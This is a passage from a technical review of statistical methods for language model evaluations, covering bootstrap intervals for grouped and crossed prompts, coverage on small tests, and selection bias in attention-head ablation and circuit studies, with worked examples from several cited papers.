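The nested intervals are 1.4 to 3.5 times as wide as the item-clustered ones. All of them are still above zero, but the interval for the separately trained model is barely so. On a stricter measure, which also compares the correct name with a third, unrelated name, all four item-clustered intervals are above zero but only two of the nested ones are.

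The nested intervals are more relevant to a claim about sentences of this kind, but they are imprecise because the released models were tested on only three templates and the separately trained one on four. With three templates, a redraw has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of containing only the template with the weakest effect. Because that chance is above 2.5%, the 2.5th percentile falls among those redraws if the effect differs clearly between templates. The same holds for the strongest template at the other end, so the interval runs roughly from the weakest template's effect to the strongest's. The bootstrap also multiplies the part of the standard error that comes from templates by √(2/3), which makes it too small. Dahiya and Blondin note the small number of groups and report both sets of intervals.

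They also ran a related experiment with six to eight templates and say that the nested intervals widened less there because there were more templates. The reported intervals don't support this. On the stricter measure, the nested intervals were 2.2 to 2.8 times as wide as the item-clustered ones, compared with 1.5 to 3.4 times in the experiment with three or four templates. More templates make an estimate of the average effect more reliable, but they don't necessarily reduce this ratio, which depends mainly on how much templates differ and how many items each one has.

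### When prompts belong to two kinds of group

Suppose researchers insert each of 50 topics into each of 20 templates, which gives 1,000 prompts. This is a crossed design, in which each prompt shares its template with 49 others and its topic with 19 others. Redrawing whole templates keeps the same 50 topics in every redraw, so the interval doesn't reflect how much the result would change with other topics.

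*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) analyses a method that resamples both templates and topics. It draws 20 templates with replacement, separately draws 50 topics with replacement, and keeps every prompt that combines a drawn template with a drawn topic. If a template is drawn twice and a topic three times, the prompt that combines them appears six times.

The table compares the methods for a case where the paired differences have a variance of 0.20. Templates account for 10% of that variance, topics for 20%, and individual prompts for the rest. The correct standard error for new templates and topics is 4.4 percentage points.

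| What each redraw takes | Typical standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Single prompts | 1.4 |
| Whole topics | 3.0 |
| Whole templates | 3.3 |
| Templates, then prompts within them | 3.5 |
| Templates and topics separately | 4.6 |

The nested method still gives intervals that are too narrow, because it redraws topics independently within each template even though an unusually hard topic is hard in all 20 templates.

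Intervals from the pigeonhole bootstrap are slightly too wide. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exactly right for crossed data, even in a complete and balanced table. Owen found that in large tables with many gaps and unequal groups, the pigeonhole bootstrap overestimates the variance by about twice the variance from redrawing single observations. This excess matters little when groups are large. In Netflix's data on more than 100 million film ratings, for example, redrawing single ratings would understate the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,200. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends the method to more than two kinds of group, such as templates, topics and judges in a language model evaluation.

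Dahiya and Blondin used a crossed interval, which accounts for variation across both templates and name pairs, in one experiment that replaced the second mention of the repeated name with a different name. Over 800 prompts, the model's preference for the correct name rose by 0.833, with an interval from 0.681 to 1.023.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) instead used a nested bootstrap on partly crossed data, redrawing 53 "runners" (the units that produced the answers) and then the cases within each. According to the paper, this corrects for the main source of dependence but is not a full crossed redraw of the shared cases. The intervals may therefore be too narrow for claims about new cases, as in the example with templates and topics.

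If an evaluation has only one template or one judge, no version of the bootstrap can measure the variation between templates or judges, because every redraw contains the same one.

### Why redrawing a chosen subset does not undo the choice

Suppose a researcher picks the three questions with the largest gaps out of the eight and bootstraps them. Their mean gap is 25.1 points, and the percentile interval runs from 13.2 to 32.1. The interval is very wide, but it still excludes 12.9, the mean gap across all eight. Every redraw comes from the same three questions, so the five with smaller gaps can never appear. Redrawing answers or whole groups within the subset has the same limitation.

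If researchers kept the data for all candidates and chose by a fixed rule, they can include the choice in the bootstrap. In the earlier example, they tested an instruction on 20 categories of prompts and chose the category with the largest measured effect. The procedure is:

1. Redraw the prompts within each of the 20 categories, keeping related prompts together.
2. Apply the same rule to the redrawn data and find the new winner.
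3. Subtract that category's effect in the original data from its effect in the redraw.
4. Average this difference over many redraws to estimate how much the rule overstates a winner's effect.
5. Subtract the average from the original winner's measured effect.

The third step is essential because taking the percentiles of the redrawn winners' effects would make the problem worse. Each redraw adds new noise, and the rule again favours whichever category benefits from it. The table shows average results, relative to the average category, for the two sample sizes in the earlier example. The true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points.

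| | Standard error 4 | Standard error 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured lead of the winner | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Average lead of the winners in the redraws | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Overstatement estimated by the bootstrap | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Corrected lead | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| True lead | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The correction works well when measurements are precise, but when they are noisy it removes only about three quarters of the overstatement, and the corrected lead is still twice the true one. This is because the redraws use the measured effects in place of the true ones. The measured effects have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, compared with 2 for the true effects, so the categories seem to differ more than they do and the winner's lead seems to depend less on luck than it does.

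The bootstrap is even less suitable for finding the single most striking prompt. According to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, it fails altogether for the largest value in a sample. No redraw can contain a prompt more extreme than those in the original sample, and about 63% of redraws contain that sample's most extreme prompt.

Researchers can also choose a category using the prompts in each redraw, then measure its effect on that category's left-out prompts. Each redraw leaves out about 37% of all prompts. This removes the bias from using the same prompts twice, but the average across redraws describes the rule for choosing a category, not the category originally chosen. As with splitting the data in half, the chosen categories also have a smaller true lead, on average, than the one chosen with all the data. If prompts share templates, the left-out prompts must come from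 templates that don't appear in the redraw. Otherwise, researchers would choose and test the category on close variants of the same prompt.

All of this requires a complete record of the candidates and a rule that a computer can repeat. Exploratory work often has neither. For example, someone reads some answers, notices a striking one and writes more prompts like it. Redrawing the final prompts can't reproduce those decisions or recover prompts that nobody recorded. Even repeating the choice perfectly would not reveal dilution or an error that the judge makes on every prompt.

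## Tests of interval methods on small and grouped evaluations

A single evaluation can't show whether a method's 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time, because the true value is unknown. In a simulation, researchers set the true value, generate many data sets from it and count how many of the intervals contain it. They can run a similar test by drawing small samples from a completed evaluation and treating the full result as the true value.

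### Coverage on small sets of independent questions

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with questions scored right or wrong. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies treating the average of many independent scores as normally distributed. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which gives 80,000 sets. They then built intervals by several methods and repeated the experiment five times.

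With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The coverage for smaller tests can be calculated directly from the same assumptions.

| Questions | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Tests with all answers right or all wrong | Coverage in the other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 77% | 18% | 94% |
| 30 | 87% | 6% | 94% |
| 100 | 92.5% | 2% | 94% |

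Most of the shortfall comes from tests in which the model got everything right or everything wrong. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and misses the true accuracy. The bootstrap has the same defect, and its coverage in the simulation was also well below 95%.

The simulation produced many of these extreme scores because it made all accuracies equally likely. In a real evaluation, coverage depends on the true rate. With 30 questions, the usual interval covers a true accuracy of 50% about 96% of the time, but a true accuracy of 95% only 78% of the time. Coverage is also low for rates near zero, such as a 5% rate of harmful answers.

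Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single rate. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate θ for which

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n),

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. It uses the standard error that each candidate rate would imply, so it keeps some width even when p is 0 or 1. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all rates are equally likely. After S successes in n questions, the probability distribution for the true rate is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval contains the middle 95% of it. They also tested the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval, which never has less than the stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

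Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 20 independent prompts. The usual interval and the bootstrap interval both run from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16.1%, the Bayesian one from 0.1% to 16.1%, and the exact one from 0% to 16.8%. By these last three intervals, the result is compatible with a harmful answer to one prompt in seven.

The Bayesian interval had an advantage in this simulation because it assumes that all accuracies are equally likely, and the simulation drew them that way. Its average coverage therefore had to be 95%. But the Wilson interval also did well without making this assumption, and Bowyer and colleagues ran further checks with other distributions of true accuracy. When the true accuracy is 95% and there are 30 questions, both intervals have 94% coverage.

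Neither formula applies directly to a difference between two conditions. Bowyer and colleagues report that the normal approximation also gives unreliable intervals for comparisons between two models on small tests. If the scores are ratings on a long scale, the differences are rarely all identical, so a zero-width interval is unlikely. The main correction needed is then the larger multiplier of the t interval, as with the eight questions on emergent misalignment.

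Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions, with each group's accuracy varying around the model's overall accuracy. On small tests, intervals based on clustered standard errors still fell short of their stated coverage. They assumed strong grouping, with an average correlation of about 0.6 between two answers in the same group. They favour Bayesian models for such data because these models can include the groups directly. But a Bayesian model also needs an assumption about how groups differ, which is hard to test with only a handful of groups.

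### Why a few groups are not enough

The block bootstrap's percentile interval is usually too narrow when there are few groups, as it was for the eight questions on emergent misalignment. This happens because the method underestimates how much groups vary and doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

One can calculate how much this reduces coverage for groups of equal size with normally distributed averages. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured coverage on two real evaluations. The first was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu used the published results of 129 AI systems and repeatedly drew 40 tasks from one to eight repositories. The second was GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Qiu drew 100 problems from 10 to 100 templates, using answers from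 a small open model. An interval counted as correct if it contained the score on the full set.

| Groups in the sample | Calculated coverage of the block bootstrap | Measured, SWE-bench Verified | Measured, GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2 | 50% | 53% | – |
| 4 | 81% | 82% | – |
| 8 | 89% | 91% | – |
| 10 | 90% | – | 85% |
| 20 | 93% | – | 93% |
| 50 | 94% | – | 97% |

The close agreement on SWE-bench Verified is partly luck, because the calculation does not account for the large differences in size among the 12 repositories or for the 3 to 4 point drop in average score when they are drawn with equal probability. On GSM-Symbolic, the coverage with ten templates is below the calculated value, probably because Qiu fixed the mix of difficulty levels, with only three or four templates at each of the three levels.

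The ordinary interval, which ignores groups, can do worse or better than the block bootstrap, which resamples whole groups. On GSM-Symbolic, the template accounts for about three quarters of the variance in how often the model solves a problem. When 100 problems came from ten templates instead of 100, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points, but the ordinary interval stayed about 13 to 14 points wide, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The block bootstrap's coverage was 85%, which was still too low but clearly better.

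On SWE-bench Verified, the repository typically accounts for about 3% of the variance. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the ordinary interval still had 83% coverage, but the block bootstrap's interval had no width, so it had zero coverage. A block bootstrap can therefore be less cautious than an ordinary interval.

A t interval calculated from the group averages restores the coverage if the groups are of similar size and their averages are roughly normal. The multiplier is 2.26 for ten groups, 3.18 for four and 12.7 for two. With two groups, the interval is usually too wide to be useful, but that width is appropriate because two groups provide little information about others. Other options include small-sample corrections and the wild cluster bootstrap. Qiu points out that these help but still depend on the groups in the sample.

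Qiu proposes estimating the correlation within groups from other results. For GSM-Symbolic, a pilot on variants of 15 other questions gave a correlation of 0.74. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7. Multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of this, 2.77, raises it from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured standard deviation of 9.2. For SWE-bench Verified, the correlation came from the published results of ten other systems.

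On samples with few groups, the widened intervals had 93 to 98% coverage on GSM-Symbolic and 94 to 95% on SWE-bench Verified, even with a single repository. Their coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The pilot estimates of the correlation were also much less stable under this scoring rule, ranging from 0 to 0.61.

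Qiu also shows that a large correlation within groups doesn't always require a wider interval. MATH-500, another mathematics test, has 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each sample contained only 12 of the combinations, the ordinary interval had 58% coverage, and the same correction raised it to 95%. But when every sample had the same mix of subjects and levels, the ordinary interval already had 99% coverage, because differences between subjects don't add to the uncertainty when researchers fix the mix in advance.

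### Ten families of business questions

In some published evaluations, resampling groups instead of single items changed whether the interval included zero. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, tested software agents that answer business questions from a database. The correct response may be a number, a request for clarification or a refusal. Lee's agent, which combined a small language model with fixed rules and checks, responded correctly on 53.7% of 80 test tasks, compared with 30.0% for a larger model without those rules and checks.

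Before the test, Lee decided to calculate the interval by resampling tasks and to write that the agent "outperforms" the larger model only if the interval excluded zero. But the 80 tasks came from only ten template families, so Lee also resampled families as a check. The second row of the table compares the agent with a small model that had seen a few worked examples.

| Lee's agent compared with | Gain in points | Interval, redrawing 80 tasks | Interval, redrawing 10 families |
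|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +23.7 | +11.2 to +37.5 | −12.5 to +56.2 |
| Small model with examples | +26.2 | +13.7 to +40.0 | −7.5 to +57.5 |

In the first comparison, the interval computed from families is 2.6 times as wide as the one computed from tasks. The 80 tasks carry about as much information as 12 independent tasks, according to the design-effect formula.

The results by type of task explain why. The agent and the larger model did equally well on the 32 standard questions and on eight that invited a forbidden action. The agent's whole gain of 19 tasks came from the other 40, where the question was ambiguous, had no answer in the database or involved a column that had changed. The larger model got none of these right, while the agent got all eight changed-column tasks, seven of the 16 unanswerable ones and four of the 16 ambiguous ones. The ambiguous tasks came from just two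 families, so a test with a different mix of families could show a much larger gain or none.

Lee kept the planned wording because changing the method after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of pre-registration. He also calls the planned interval optimistic and notes that a bootstrap over ten groups is itself unreliable. He concludes that the data support the direction of the effect but not a precise estimate of its size.

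That is fair for these ten families but generous for new ones. The interval from families implies that the gain is only about 1.3 standard errors above zero. If the families are of similar size, the t correction for ten groups widens the interval to about −18 to +65 points. Lee also discloses that some phrases in the agent's word list could only have come from the test questions. He removed them before the test, but he acknowledges that knowledge of the questions may already have influenced the design. None of these intervals accounts for that possible influence.

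### Narrower intervals from fewer groups

Redrawing groups can also make an interval too narrow. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested whether a language model answers science questions better after reading a long description of how a relevant specialist works. It compared these profiles with four alternatives, such as a one-line instruction or the profile of an unrelated profession, on nine sets of questions, for a total of 36 comparisons.

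Kassis calculated the 36 intervals in three ways. Seven excluded zero when he redrew whole subject groups, four when he redrew questions within each group, and three when he redrew questions regardless of group. If the profiles made no difference, about two of 36 valid intervals would exclude zero by chance.

Redrawing groups gave the most results that exclude zero, although it usually widens intervals and so should have given the fewest. This was at least partly because some question sets had very few groups. On a set of questions about laboratory protocols, the profile lowered accuracy by 1.4 points compared with the one-line instruction. The interval was −3.7 to +1.0 from redrawing questions but −2.0 to −1.0 from redrawing groups. The average of redrawn groups always falls within the range of the original group averages, so if a few groups happen to have similar averages, the interval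 will be narrow however noisy each average is.

The same happened on a set of climate questions, where the profile raised accuracy by 0.9 points. Redrawing questions gave an interval of −0.9 to +2.7, and redrawing groups gave +0.3 to +1.9. Someone who redrew groups and looked only at these two sets could have reported harm on one and a benefit on the other.

Kassis had planned to redraw groups for every set, but he redrew questions instead for the four sets with fewer than eight groups and disclosed the change. Under this mixed rule, four of the 36 intervals excluded zero. None of the 36 differences was significant in a separate test that corrected for the four comparisons on each set. The average difference from the one-line instruction was −0.6 points, with an interval of −1.5 to +0.2.

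His overall conclusion that the profiles didn't consistently improve accuracy therefore doesn't depend on the resampling method, although the method often affected whether a particular interval excluded zero.

### When the outcome itself is rare

Burnat and Davidson's pilot on evaluation framings had perfectly balanced groups, with the same number of responses to each of its 20 requests. One of its main results still depended on the interval method. They compared OLMo-3-Instruct with its base model to test whether the further training changed how an evaluation framing affects harmful answers, relative to the neutral framing.

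A logistic regression estimated that the factor by which the evaluation framing multiplied the odds of a harmful answer was 0.37 times as large in the trained model as in the base model (coefficient −0.988). The p-value was 0.025 with clustered standard errors, but 0.18 with a bootstrap that resampled the 20 requests 1,000 times. For refusals, the two methods gave similar p-values of 0.050 and 0.062.

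The bootstrap test divides each redraw's deviation from the original coefficient by that redraw's standard error. The p-value is the share of redraws in which this ratio is at least as large as the original coefficient divided by its standard error. Burnat and Davidson kept 0.025 as the main result for harmful answers because some redraws contained almost no harmful answers, which makes the standard errors unstable. They also report that the coefficient was negative in 99.5% of the redraws and that its median, −1.07, was close to the original. They excluded the 26 of 1,000 redraws in which the regression failed.

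Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. The only sign of instability they report is that a quarter of the redraws had standard errors above 0.73, compared with a median of 0.42. Larger standard errors make the ratio smaller, so this can't explain why so many ratios were large. Very small standard errors or extreme coefficients in other redraws could, but the paper doesn't report how often these occurred.

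The p-value of 0.025 also has weaknesses. It relies on the normal approximation, and a t distribution for 20 groups gives about 0.04. The clustered standard error depends on the same few harmful answers that destabilised the bootstrap, and most of the trained model's harmful answers came from a single request. The regression was the pre-registered method, so its result was not chosen to suit the data. But so few requests led to harmful answers that neither p-value is a dependable measure of the evidence. Adding requests that sometimes lead to harmful answers would help more than analysing these 20 another way.

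### Counting the effective number of groups

Unequal groups make the problem worse, because an average over many groups may depend mostly on one. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, use a formula for the effective number of groups:

K_eff = (sum of the group sizes)² / (sum of the squared group sizes).

If all groups are the same size, K_eff equals the number of groups. If one group has half of the records and 19 others share the rest equally, K_eff is only 3.8. If all records within each group were identical, the design effect would reduce the effective sample size to K_eff independent records.

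Han and colleagues studied whether language models can detect when a set of passages no longer contains the chain of facts needed to answer a question. They broke the chain by replacing a name in one passage. Since a model might react to any edit, they also made harmless edits that left the chain intact. Their measure, selectivity, is positive when a model reacts more strongly to a broken chain than to a harmless edit. Before testing an untrained model as a judge on new examples from the MuSiQue data set, they predicted that its selectivity would be positive.

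The prediction passed the planned test, with a selectivity of 0.139 and an interval of 0.025 to 0.262 from resampling individual examples. But many examples shared documents, and when Han and colleagues resampled these connected examples as groups, the interval widened to −0.089 to 0.341.

They call such an interval informative only if three conditions hold: the largest group has at most half of the records, K_eff is at least 20, and each subset they analyse has at least 20 groups. The MuSiQue examples formed 52 groups but had a K_eff of 18.2, so they narrowly missed the second condition. Grouping them by passage title instead gave a K_eff of 2.0. In the second data set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, one group contained 76% of the records, which keeps K_eff below 2. Redrawing its groups gave an interval of 0.054 to 0.255, only slightly wider than the original 0.085 to 0.234. This similarity is not reassuring,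 because the data set has too few independent groups to show how much results vary between them.

Han and colleagues warn that they chose the rule after seeing results. They had set only the limit on the largest group before the first analysis by groups, and they added the other two conditions later. They therefore don't use the rule to dismiss the MuSiQue interval that includes zero. They keep the planned verdict but don't claim that it holds when the data are grouped, and they don't count an uninformative interval as evidence either way.

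The threshold of 20 is also somewhat arbitrary. By the earlier calculation, the block bootstrap has about 93% coverage with either 18 or 20 equal groups, so the rule is more useful for identifying severe cases such as 2WikiMultiHopQA than for separating 18.2 from 20.

Passing the rule doesn't guarantee a reliable interval either. Burnat and Davidson's pilot has 20 equal groups, so its K_eff is 20. But K_eff is below 3 when calculated from only the trained model's 48 harmful answers instead of all responses, because 29 of those answers came from one request. For rare outcomes, calculating K_eff this way gives better warning that an interval may be unreliable.

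Han and colleagues later tested the same judge on 2,276 pairs of examples from a third data set, HotpotQA, which had enough independent groups. The interval for selectivity was −0.007 to +0.042, so the earlier result did not replicate. The upper limit is less than a third of the original estimate of 0.139. The effect may still be real on MuSiQue, because the new examples came from a different source and excluded frequently reused documents. But the interval from redrawing single MuSiQue examples did not indicate that the effect could be so much smaller on another data set.

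## Effects attributed to selected model components

Researchers also measure effects inside a model by switching off one of its parts, or altering that part's output, and recording how the model's answers change. In a language model, every layer contains several attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. Each head adds its output to a running set of numbers that later layers use. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144.

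Ablation removes an attention head's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over other prompts. Activation patching replaces the output with the one the same head produced on a different prompt. For example, a model should continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. A researcher can run the model on the first prompt but give one head the output it produced on the second. If a plural verb then becomes more likely, that head helps carry information about whether the noun is singular or plural. A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers believe produce a behaviour.

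Researchers don't know in advance which components matter, so they usually measure all of them on the same prompts, rank them and report the top few. Because of this selection, the reported effects tend to be overestimates, which is known as the winner's curse. If none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had any effect and the measurement errors were independent, the five largest measured effects would still average about 2.2 standard errors above zero. Many circuit searches rank connections instead of heads, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. The largest of that many pure-noise measurements would be about 4.1 standard errors above zero.

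In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues described this problem in brain imaging, where researchers picked regions that responded in an experiment and then tested the response on the same recordings. They called this circular analysis, also known as double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a treatment that doesn't change the average activity of a group of neurons. If researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, those that started low seem to rise and those that started high seem to fall. This can happen by chance alone, because part of each starting value was noise that doesn't recur in the second measurement.

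Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, note that choosing what to analyse after seeing the data lets researchers adapt to differences between experiments and find effects that earlier work would not have led them to look for. Researchers can instead report everything. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, analysed connections across the whole brain instead of only between the most active regions. Those regions were almost absent from the resulting networks, so selecting them first would have given a very different picture.

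### Five heads tested on new prompts

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, generated 200 prompts, ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 100 of them and tested the top five on the other 100. Each prompt contained four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth word.

The outcome was the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct word, measured in nats. On the new prompts, ablating one of the five heads lowered it by 0.412 nats on average (interval 0.353 to 0.474), equivalent to the typical probability falling from about 44% to 29%. The average reduction for random sets of five heads was 0.029 nats, and none of 1,000 such sets had an average effect as large as that of the chosen five.

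Huang does not report the five heads' average effect on the prompts used to choose them, so the exact drop is unknown. It was probably very small, because the effects of the 144 heads had a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves. When two measurements have independent errors of the same size, their correlation equals the real share in the winner's curse formula. A real share of about 0.97 would mean that the chosen heads' lead over the average head shrank by only 3%, or about 0.01 nats. (This is approximate, since Huang correlated ranks and not the effects themselves.)

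A large effect on copying does not show that the heads are specific to copying, because ablating them might disrupt the model in general. Huang therefore subtracted the heads' effect on addition problems from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, since the effect on addition was about 0.27 nats, two thirds of the effect on copying. About 8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then committed to reporting the result of one more run, with 500 prompts per task. In that run, the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), but the effect on copying again exceeded that of every random set.

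The two claims had very different initial margins. Judging by the spread of the random sets, 0.412 was more than eight standard deviations above their average, but 0.139 was only about 1.4 above. The procedure also chose heads for their effect on copying, which does not favour heads that affect only copying. Four of the five were in the first two layers, whose output all later layers use. Using more prompts makes the estimate of the difference more precise, but it doesn't make the chosen heads more unusual, because random sets truly differ in how specific they are. The rerun also repeated the whole procedure, so it may have picked different heads.

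Addition was also an imperfect comparison because GPT-2 small got none of the problems right, so a lower probability for the correct sum may not reflect damage to any ability to add. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the difference between the tasks was 0.492 nats, and no random set matched it. The evidence for specificity is therefore weak for GPT-2 small but much stronger for DistilGPT2.

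Testing on new prompts can't reveal a mistake in the ablation itself, because the mistake would recur on any set of prompts. Huang found an existing program that zeroed part of a layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together, so it did not remove any individual head. The effects it measured had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the top five heads from the two versions did not overlap.

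### Intervals that take the chosen heads as given

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) measured Pythia-410M's preference between two possible next words. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, all either B or C, and raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changed the preference. For each of four ways of ordering the symbols, they searched the model's 384 attention heads for a set of up to 12 that accounted for the change. They then tested the same sets on three other pairs of B counts.

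| Order of the symbols | Heads chosen | Effect removed by ablation, original counts | Effect removed by ablation, new counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 83.2% |
| All Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 83.9% |
| Random | about 7 | 86.6% | 78.6% |

On the original counts, random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers removed only 2 to 7%. On the new counts, the chosen heads kept most of their effect, which fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. This drop may combine selection bias with a real difference between the counts.

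Li and colleagues used separate batches to select and evaluate the heads, but three of the four orderings allow only one prompt for each count, so both batches contained the same prompt. The original counts are therefore not an independent test, and for these three orderings there is no sample of prompts from which to calculate an interval.

Li and colleagues say that the bootstrap intervals they do calculate are conditional on the chosen heads. Like any bootstrap of a chosen subset, these intervals don't account for the chance that other prompts would have led to a different choice, or remove selection bias.

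For the random ordering, the researchers tested the whole search against chance. In each of 99 trials, they shuffled the labels for high and low counts and repeated the selection. The search can fit noise in the shuffled data just as it can in the real data, so the comparison is fair. The real result had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 trials.

Li and colleagues' best evidence comes from a different task. They chose eight heads using only symbol prompts with the answers "yes" and "no". They asked the model whether more of 16 short written reports supported one state, such as an item being open, than the opposite. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points from 77.2%, while ablating random heads lowered it by 0.8 points. Selection bias can't explain this, because they didn't use the reports to choose the heads. However, they give no uncertainty interval for the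 result, and they acknowledge that the heads may help to produce the words "yes" and "no" instead of weighing evidence.

### A direction fitted to 16 pairs

Some studies examine a direction instead of a component. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's activations that separates one kind of prompt from another. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) uses directions to check whether someone has removed a model's safety training. The test has 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts. For harmful content, each pair matches a harmful request with a similar harmless one, such as building an explosive device and building a birdhouse.

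For each layer in the middle part of the network, the method averages the activity over the harmful prompts and over the harmless ones. The difference between these averages gives the direction. The method then calculates

separation = (mean for harmful prompts − mean for harmless prompts) / pooled standard deviation,

with every prompt measured along that direction, and reports the layer with the largest separation. A score above 3.5 counts as intact safety training and a score below 2.0 as none.

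The same 16 pairs determine the direction, the layer and the score, which can inflate the score considerably. Suppose that a layer's activity varies equally and independently in 32 dimensions and has the same distribution for harmful and harmless prompts. In each dimension, the two groups' averages would typically differ by √(2/16) standard deviations by chance. Across all 32, the distance between them would be about √(32 × 2/16), or 2 standard deviations. The fitted direction would score about 2 on these pairs and about zero on new ones. Choosing the best layer adds more bias, as in the study of cultural values by Didenko and colleagues.

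Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 8.37 for harmful content, above the 95% bootstrap interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger attributes this to fitting the direction to the same pairs. That inflates the score, but it doesn't fully explain why the score is outside the interval. Every redraw comes from the same 16 pairs and includes the bias, and refitting the direction to a redraw would usually increase that bias. Two models without safety training show the opposite pattern, with scores of 0.69 and 0.48 just below their intervals. The score and the interval may also have been calculated differently, for example at different layers.

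Messenger recommends reporting the lower limit of the interval instead of the score. Four of the six instruction-trained models that passed the 3.5 threshold would then fall below it. The lower limit is more cautious, but it still comes from the same pairs used to fit the direction. Fitting the direction and choosing the layer on some pairs, then measuring the separation on others, would remove the bias.

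The bias may matter less for telling models apart. If it raises every model's score by a similar amount, a threshold based on the inflated scores can still separate them. Messenger tested this by classifying each of 14 models with thresholds set on the other 13, and 10 of the 14 classifications matched the models' labels.

### How much a circuit changes with the data

A circuit search also has to decide which connections to include. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as a problem of estimation from a sample. They define a connection's importance as

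importance = average over prompts of (output with the connection patched − normal output).

Researchers estimate this average from a limited set of prompts, then apply a rule that keeps the connections with the largest estimates.

In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often about half its mean. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Even if the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of only 10% of its value. But small errors determine which connections enter the circuit when many have similar averages near the cut-off.

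Méloux and colleagues compare circuits with the Jaccard index, a measure of overlap:

overlap = number of connections in both circuits / number in at least one of them.

If two circuits have seven connections each and share five, they have nine distinct connections in total, so their overlap is 5/9, or 0.56. Identical circuits have an overlap of 1. The same measure works for sets of heads. Li and colleagues' search with randomly ordered symbols found somewhat different heads in three runs, and the lowest overlap was 5/9.

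Méloux and colleagues redrew each data set 100 times with replacement, repeated the whole search each time and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one with instruction training and one without. The models had to name the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John, choose a singular or plural verb, and complete a date with a later year. They also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

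The average overlap was 0.561, and two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections. The average circuit error was 0.440. Méloux and colleagues also repeated the search on newly generated data sets.

| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new data sets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
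| Recipient, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Recipient, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Verb, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Verb, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Verb, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Later year, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The averages hide large differences. GPT-2 small gave the same circuit every time on the verb task. The Llama circuits for that task were fairly consistent, but their predictions differed from the full model's on about three quarters of the prompts, so a stable circuit can still be a poor account of the model.

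Méloux and colleagues attribute the low overlap under the bootstrap to limited sample size. But a redrawn set of prompts should vary about as much as a new set of the same size, so sample size doesn't explain why new data sets gave much more consistent circuits. For Llama on the recipient task, the error averaged 0.66 under the bootstrap, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, and 0.15 on new data sets. The bootstrap circuits were consistently poor, and random redrawing is unlikely to cause such a large gap. The original and new data sets probably differed in size or content as well. The average of 0.561 shows that circuits can be unstable, but it may not measure how much they would change with new prompts.

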